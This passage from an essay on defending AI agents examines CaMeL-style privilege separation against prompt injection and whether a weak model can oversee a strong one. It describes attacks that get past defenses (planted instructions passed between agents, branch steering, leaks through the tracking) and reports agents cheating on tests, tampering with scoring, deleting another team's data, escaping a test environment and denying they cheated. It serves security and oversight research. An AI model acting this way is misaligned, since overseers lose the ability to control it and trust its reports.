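The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the undefended model themselves but copied CaMeL's published figures when they could not fully reproduce them. Still, CaMeL's task completion rate was almost 30 percentage points below the undefended model's when there was no attack, and about the same during attacks.

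CaMeL also needs more computation than an ordinary agent. *Kairos* (2026) reports about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that a request involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds, which is too slow for a customer-service chatbot.

Later accounts disagree about the loss of performance. A survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a large loss when they ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with CaMeL's policies switched on and off:

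| Model | Policies | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, so they had little reason to tune CaMeL for the best results. The attack column excludes runs that did not finish.

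With the policies off, the split between the models stopped more than 99% of attacks. Turning the policies on stopped the other five but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. These results probably understate the policies' value, because the benchmark's attacks are unusually easy for the split to stop. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for that task. An attacker who knew about the split would choose attacks that use actions already in the plan, and the policies are meant to stop those attacks.

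A simpler split did nearly as well against fixed attacks. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) collected 649 attacks that had worked on a single agent, and split the agent into one that reads and one that acts. The split alone cut the success rate to 0.31%, or two attacks. Putting the text into a fixed format without splitting the agent cut it only to 14.18%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues got equally good figures without any such division by having a second model remove suspicious instructions from each tool's output before the main model read it. With GPT-4o, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded and the agent completed 74.1% of its tasks, many more than with CaMeL. Their main conclusion was that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is therefore poor evidence for either method. The better argument for CaMeL is that anyone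 can read the code that would refuse a forbidden action, whereas a filter depends on how a model reacts to attacks nobody has tried yet.

### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether CaMeL still works when several agents share a job and each has its own copy. In one test, a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent reads the database, a second coordinates the work, and a third sends messages. An instruction planted in the database does not affect the first two agents' plans, because their privileged models never receive it. But the coordinating agent includes the summary in its request to the third agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model therefore reads the planted instruction and also emails the data to an outsider.

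Every agent followed its own rules, but the failure happened because the tags were lost between agents. The researchers' fix gives each request separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions, and the tags stay attached to the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents, using five models and no policies. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL in each agent, and none with the repair. Results differed widely between models. Without any defence, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against the newer GPT-5.5, though they warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

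Stronger models also lost less performance. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most failures happened because the privileged model has to finish its plan before it sees any data. If a result shows that the job needs another step, an ordinary agent can add one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in the plan.

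This is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because the plan must allow for whatever might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. The paper's main result is that CaMeL retained up to 57% of an agent's performance, meaning that it solved 62 of 109 tasks an undefended agent had solved when it had five attempts at each. It solved 31 on the first attempt.

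Attackers can also exploit those branches. A plan may include a step for closing cookie notices, and an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click it. The plan runs exactly as written, but the attacker has influenced which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tested two defenses, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking an independent model for a second opinion, but some attacks got past both.

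*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) moves the check to requests leaving the computer and compares them with an approved list of the operations each website offers. This restores rules that code can enforce, but the check still cannot assess the meaning of free text or detect a harmful effect behind a request that looks valid.

### Designs that trust the planner less

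CaMeL's split assumes that the privileged model writes an honest plan. If that plan were designed to harm the user, only the policies could block it. Some later designs treat the planning model as hostile too.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that gives the model a reference number and a short summary in place of a protected document. When the model asks to send the document to someone, a policy program must approve that exact request, and a separate program carries it out only if nothing has changed since the approval. With GPT-4o mini, the system completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and four of 629 attacks succeeded. An undefended agent completed 68 tasks, and 198 attacks succeeded against it.

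*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a compiler as the enforcing layer. The agent writes its actions as Scala programs, and the compiler rejects any program in which code that handles secret data could also write a file or contact the network. The agent can read outside text and change its plans while it works, because the protection does not depend on what it has read. However, programmers can mark parts of the library as safe without the compiler's full checks. These parts deserve the closest inspection, because Java's sandbox often failed through trusted library code.

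*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) keeps CaMeL but checks the whole plan before any of it runs. Suppose a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL checks each action only when the plan reaches it, so it might do an hour's analysis before finding that the plan has no approval step. CaMeLoT finds the omission at the start and shows the model what to repair. However, it can also block some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

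Other designs accept weaker guarantees for better performance. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets the agent that reads outside text send short hints to the one that acts. It reports far fewer successful attacks but does not prove that a cleverer hint would fail. *Kairos* decides most cases by fixed rules and consults a model about the rest, which added only 17.7% to token use in ordinary runs.

### Wrong answers that break no rule

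Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on an interpreter whose data-tracking rules they proved sound with a proof-checking program. Two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents, so the agent did what the user asked with data from the file the user named.

According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers saw the same case in their results and consider it outside what the system is meant to prevent. Code that tracks sources can stop it only by banning all payments based on files. When Garby and colleagues imposed such a ban, the number of tasks Randori completed with one model fell from 36 to 30 of 48.

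Bernstein's test for confined code, based on what an attacker gains by taking it over, can also be applied to quarantined models. A model that summarises a single email nearly passes, because the email's author could have written anything that appears in the summary. A model that combines the email with private notes or other people's messages fails, because the attacker can also affect what the user learns from those.

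### Leaks through the tracking

Garby and colleagues also found two ways for secret information to leak without CaMeL tagging it. The first can occur when a line of the plan does not run. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the plan changes it to "no" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, that line never runs, so the interpreter does not tag the variable as depending on the balance. Later steps can then treat the variable as public, even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

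The second leak can occur when a plan fails and CaMeL tries again, using ordinary code outside the part that tracks data. Whether a policy blocked the plan may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question. One answer is harmless, but 20 can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to work out any balance below a million dollars to the nearest dollar.

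Both faults are in the enforcing code and would exist even if neither model made a mistake. Randori avoids the second by testing plans on simulated data until one works, and only then using the real account. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of CaMeL does not retry failed plans, but it still has the first fault.

### Who writes the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users have to decide which recipients are trusted and which data may go where, and that people who have to approve too many actions start approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he struggles to think through such policies himself.

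Better policies would recover only some of the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues cite another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with the policies off and eight with them on. CaMeL completed seven with policies on. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks require sending data to places no secure policy would allow, and suggested asking the user in those cases.

Randori instead lets the planning model declare which untrusted values it will use for a sensitive action before it sees any outside text, so an attacker cannot influence the choice. But Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops the planner from approving too much, and for the values it approves, the protection again depends on a model's judgement.

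## Does the case for separation carry over to a weak model checking a strong one?

The argument for privilege separation in software depends on six premises:

1. The suspect part can do its job without dangerous powers.
2. Its requests are few and easy to check.
3. The trusted part is small enough for people to audit.
4. The parts fail independently.
5. The enforcing layer holds.
6. Upkeep continues as the system changes.

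Real programs only partly satisfy these premises. Separation has still helped, because a failed premise usually weakens the protection without removing it. In paired-model oversight, the untrusted model takes the place of the part of the program that an attacker might take over, and the checking model does some of the privileged monitor's work. The software record supports this arrangement only as far as the same premises hold for the two models.

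### Useful work that needs dangerous powers

OpenSSH's exposed process needs almost no privileges to decode packets from strangers, because decoding takes only the packets and some memory. Some AI jobs are similar. CaMeL's quarantined model, for example, can pick an address out of an email without any tools.

The jobs companies most want strong models for are different. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production software. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at agents inside several AI companies in early 2026, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that the agents were doing significant engineering work.

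Overseers can deny such an agent some powers, like internet access, but the code it writes will later run with all the powers of the finished program. Suppose an agent in a perfect sandbox writes a new version of a company's backup software. The agent has no access to the backups, but once staff install the software, the code it wrote can read and delete all of them. The equivalent in OpenSSH would be the unprivileged child writing the next version of the monitor.

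Software developers can also drop a feature that is too dangerous, as OpenSSH's developers did with compression before login. But overseers use a strong model because its work is hard to replace, so restricting what it can do often removes the benefit too. CaMeL, for example, completed far fewer ordinary office tasks than an undefended agent. How much engineering work a model could do under similar restrictions is unknown.

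### Requests that someone has to understand

OpenSSH's monitor accepts only about 20 types of request, and few of them at any one stage of a login. Even so, an attacker who controlled the unprivileged child process could once have made the monitor check one user's password and then log in a different user. An AI agent's output is open-ended text or code that no list of acceptable forms covers, so the checking model has to judge what the output means.

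*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several programming teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A monitor with a list of permitted operations would probably have allowed this, since deleting files was the job. To object, a checker would have to find out who was using the file and understand why that mattered. A language model can do this, which is the main reason to use one as a checker. But its verdict is a judgement, and nobody can predict when it will be wrong.

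Public evidence on how well models make such judgements is limited. METR's *November 2025 progress report* described methods for measuring automated monitoring as still under development. In 2026, AISI used a model to search the records of other models' work for cheating. Its researchers revised this model several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cases that people had found by hand. They still treat the counts as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, ran a similar search in which people confirmed every reported case of successful cheating, and it also warns that the search may have missed some.

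Checking was fairly easy in AISI's study because the rules were explicit and some models made little effort to hide what they were doing. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took those actions anyway. A model that was trying to deceive its overseers would probably leave less evidence.

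Estimates of cheating also vary widely between studies. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 records individually. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, another cybersecurity benchmark. This gap is a reason not to rely on a single published rate. It doesn't measure how much cheating NIST missed, because the first figure is a share of passes and the second is a share of all logs, and the models probably differed too.

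An outside review of Anthropic's safeguards is more direct evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the company's August 2026 report. The reviewers read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions.

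### Is checking easier than doing?

A weak model may still be an adequate checker, because checking an answer can take much less ability than producing it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. Similarly, a weak model can run a program's tests even if it couldn't have written the program.

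A check works well when passing it amounts to doing the job. Otherwise, a model can aim to pass the check without doing the job. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work.

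Tests also cover less than overseers care about. They can show that a faster billing program still produces the right bills, but not that it does nothing else. To be sure of that, a checker has to understand every part of the program, which may be almost as hard as writing it. The reply is therefore strong for mathematics and for code with a complete specification, but much weaker when overseers need to know whether a large piece of work contains anything harmful.

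### A trusted part that nobody can read

People can read all 900 lines of OpenSSH's monitor, and seL4's developers proved that their kernel meets its specification. A checking model is smaller than the model it checks, but it still consists of millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read them and work out how the model will behave.

Overseers have to rely on testing instead. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on a way to test whether a more capable model would work against the people controlling it. AI companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. A model may also act differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own simulations of misbehaviour. Anthropic chose its main examples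 from runs in which the model did not mention being tested, but says this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

The best reason to trust a weak model is therefore its limited ability, since a model that gets simple tasks wrong would probably also make mistakes in a long deception. Anthropic uses a related argument even for its strong models. One of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

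But the weakness that makes a model easier to trust also makes it a worse checker. Software doesn't have this conflict, because a short monitor program can check a password as well as a long program can, and it is easier to audit. Widening the gap in ability between two models makes the checker more trustworthy but less useful. Nobody has publicly shown that there is a gap at which the checker is both trustworthy enough and useful enough, or that the same gap would still work as models improve.

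Low ability is also no guarantee of good conduct. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. These are eight of the 20 models, with some of the figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

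| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, a newer model from the same developer. Overseers who chose an older model as the checker because it was less capable could end up with one that cheats far more often. A model that cheats on set tasks may have no hidden aims, but as a checker it might approve work it had hardly examined.

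A model's tendency to cheat also varies with its instructions. In Kouremetis' study, the strictest instructions reduced the average tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A low score on one test is therefore only modest evidence of how a model would behave as a checker, where its instructions and task would be different.

### People as a further check

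People can correct some of the checking model's errors by reviewing what it flags. OpenSSH's monitor has to answer within a fraction of a second, but an organisation can delay a suspicious action until somebody has checked it.

How much this helps depends largely on false alarms. Suppose a strong model takes 100,000 actions a day and ten of them are harmful. If the checking model flags nine of those ten and 1% of the harmless actions, human reviewers receive about 1,009 flags a day. If they have time to examine only 100, chosen at random, they can expect to find about one harmful action. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about 109 flags, and by examining 100 of them they could expect to find about eight.

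In either case, nobody reviews the tenth harmful action, because the checking model never flagged it. Something similar happened in Anthropic's search for agents that had broken into outside systems. The company relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set containing the fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. People could not have done the later, wider search by themselves. One person reading a transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million that received a closer automated review.

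### Models that fail together

In some browser attacks, the attackers needed a separate flaw for each barrier because different organisations had written the code. Two AI models are rarely as independent, since they may come from the same developer, and even rival developers train on much of the same text. The two models may therefore share blind spots.

Anthropic's risk report is consistent with this concern. The company considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if a model's misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. One plausible reason is that some of the safeguards are themselves AI models, which might have the same misalignment.

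A checking model also has to read the other model's output, which can change how it behaves. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did so after seeing a cheat that was accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These figures may not carry over to a checking model, because the agents were doing similar work to the teammates they copied and a checker has a different job. But they show that even when two models each behave well alone, their failures can stop being independent once one reads the other's output.

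Dividing the work can also make agents less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

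No program could meet both the detection goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient, even if nobody else were treated. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but one and five points for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour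 in a different kind of team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program. When they did notice that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's. The researchers tried several changes to the basic team and estimated how much each one helped across the five models. They then estimated how much of the gain remained after allowing for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it:

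| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught, compared with the basic team | Gain left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers and was responsible for the safety of the whole program. Most of the benefit of having one disappears in the last column, which suggests that the lead helped by getting the team to test and repair the program. The written specification seems instead to have made the agents more cautious from the start. Combining the two was the most reliable arrangement on both programming tasks, though the evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker on the news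 recommender.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. This counts against paired-model oversight, because a reviewer that approves or rejects each piece of work does nearly the same job as a checking model. OpenSMTPD's developers made a similar mistake when they had the privileged side of their mail server rely on a check by the unprivileged side.

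The remedy also conflicts with least privilege. The safety lead could change any file in the project, which helped it fix problems that began in other agents' work, but an attacker who misleads a checker with such broad powers can do more damage. Srinivasan and colleagues did not face this conflict, because all their agents were cooperative. They also tested only Claude models. Their results are good evidence that a second model can overlook problems a single one would have caught, but they don't show how well a checker would do against a model that was working against it.

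### The sandbox and the records

Paired-model oversight depends on ordinary operating systems, virtual machines and access controls to confine the untrusted model and keep it away from the checking model and the logs. Attackers have escaped browser sandboxes through flaws in or around such layers, and OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment. A browser sandbox faces whichever attackers target it, but the untrusted model may be one of the most capable attackers available.

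The best evidence that this layer has protected monitors and logs, which matter most for checking, comes from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of the incidents, an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five an agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

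That condition is serious because OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the tests from which its agents escaped. The collection may also be unrepresentative, since people are less likely to learn of an incident if the agent erased the evidence. The collection is still reassuring about the agents METR studied. METR judged that keeping a rogue copy of a model running despite a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond those agents' observed abilities.

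The timing of the check also matters. OpenSSH's monitor decides before anything happens. Anthropic has some safeguards that block actions, but its risk report also describes monitoring that examines records afterwards. Reading a transcript an hour later may be soon enough to remove a bad line of code, but it is too late to prevent the theft of a secret.

### Checks that have to keep up

Users noticed at once when OpenSSH's system-call filter became too strict, but nobody noticed for years when a safeguard was deleted from the same program. Gaps in AI oversight can also go unnoticed for a long time. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), mentions an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic did not notice at the time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another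 disclosure from the same Anthropic report, that in one instance unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

Developers also replace their models far more often than software projects redesign their boundaries. Each new model may have abilities that the checking model has never encountered, and Anthropic warns in its report that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers expect that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, even if they cheat no more often.

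Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence that paired-model oversight works, and the main protection, the models' limited abilities, weakens with each stronger model.

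There are signs that this is already happening. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

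Unlike the maintainers of a login server, who cannot choose when a better attacker arrives, an AI company can test a new model against its current checks and delay using it if they are inadequate. Outside assessors can also check a company more than once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. It considers repeated assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale, by which time staff may have been using it for months.

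### What one caught attempt is worth

Repeated attempts usually favour an attacker. An attacker loses little when an attack on a browser fails, and blocking that attacker doesn't stop the others. An untrusted model is in a weaker position because its copies are identical. If a checking model catches one copy in a clear attempt at sabotage, the overseers learn something about every copy and can withdraw them all.

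Even a poor checker can be useful if it gets many chances to catch a model. Suppose it catches only one harmful act in ten, and a model would need 20 to do serious damage. If detections are independent, the checker has an 88% chance of catching at least one. This is probably the best argument for pairing a strong model with a much weaker one, and nothing in the software record works quite like it.

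The calculation fails if a single act is enough, or if the checking model has a blind spot that covers all 20. It also assumes that people recognise what they have caught. OpenAI staff, for example, had seen an agent using the internet without permission weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Overseers may also be unable to tell a mistake from a deliberate act, a difficulty Anthropic raises about its own simulations. One instance of cheating is also weak evidence of hidden aims if the model cheats in half of its runs anyway.

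Rejecting bad work doesn't necessarily stop the behaviour either. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they could see. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work in view, compared with 32% of those that had not.

Still, companies have responded to what they caught. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. Withdrawing a model altogether would be far more disruptive, especially at a company where it writes most of the code.

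### A model that may not be hostile

Chromium's developers know that hostile websites exist, so a browser sandbox that failed against 30% of real attackers would be a poor one. Nobody knows whether any present model would work against its overseers in a sustained way, and Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected in its models. If that is right, an imperfect checker may be good enough. For example, if there were a 2% chance that a model is hostile and a 30% chance that a hostile model would get past the checks, the overall chance of a successful attack would be 0.6%.

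The 2% is the weak point because it is only an assumption. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although they agreed the risk was low. The two chances may also be linked, because the abilities that would let a model hide its aims during testing could also help it get past the checking model.

Models can do harm without being hostile. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in AISI's tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, discusses the concern that such behaviour is a warning sign for higher-stakes settings. InternetUA mentions some support for this from an Anthropic study in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went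 on to misbehave more seriously.

Careless or cheating models are much easier for a checking model to catch than hostile ones, because they often leave the evidence in plain view. Programmers have long read one another's changes before accepting them, mostly to catch mistakes. A checking model can be useful in the same way even if most of the premises behind privilege separation don't hold.
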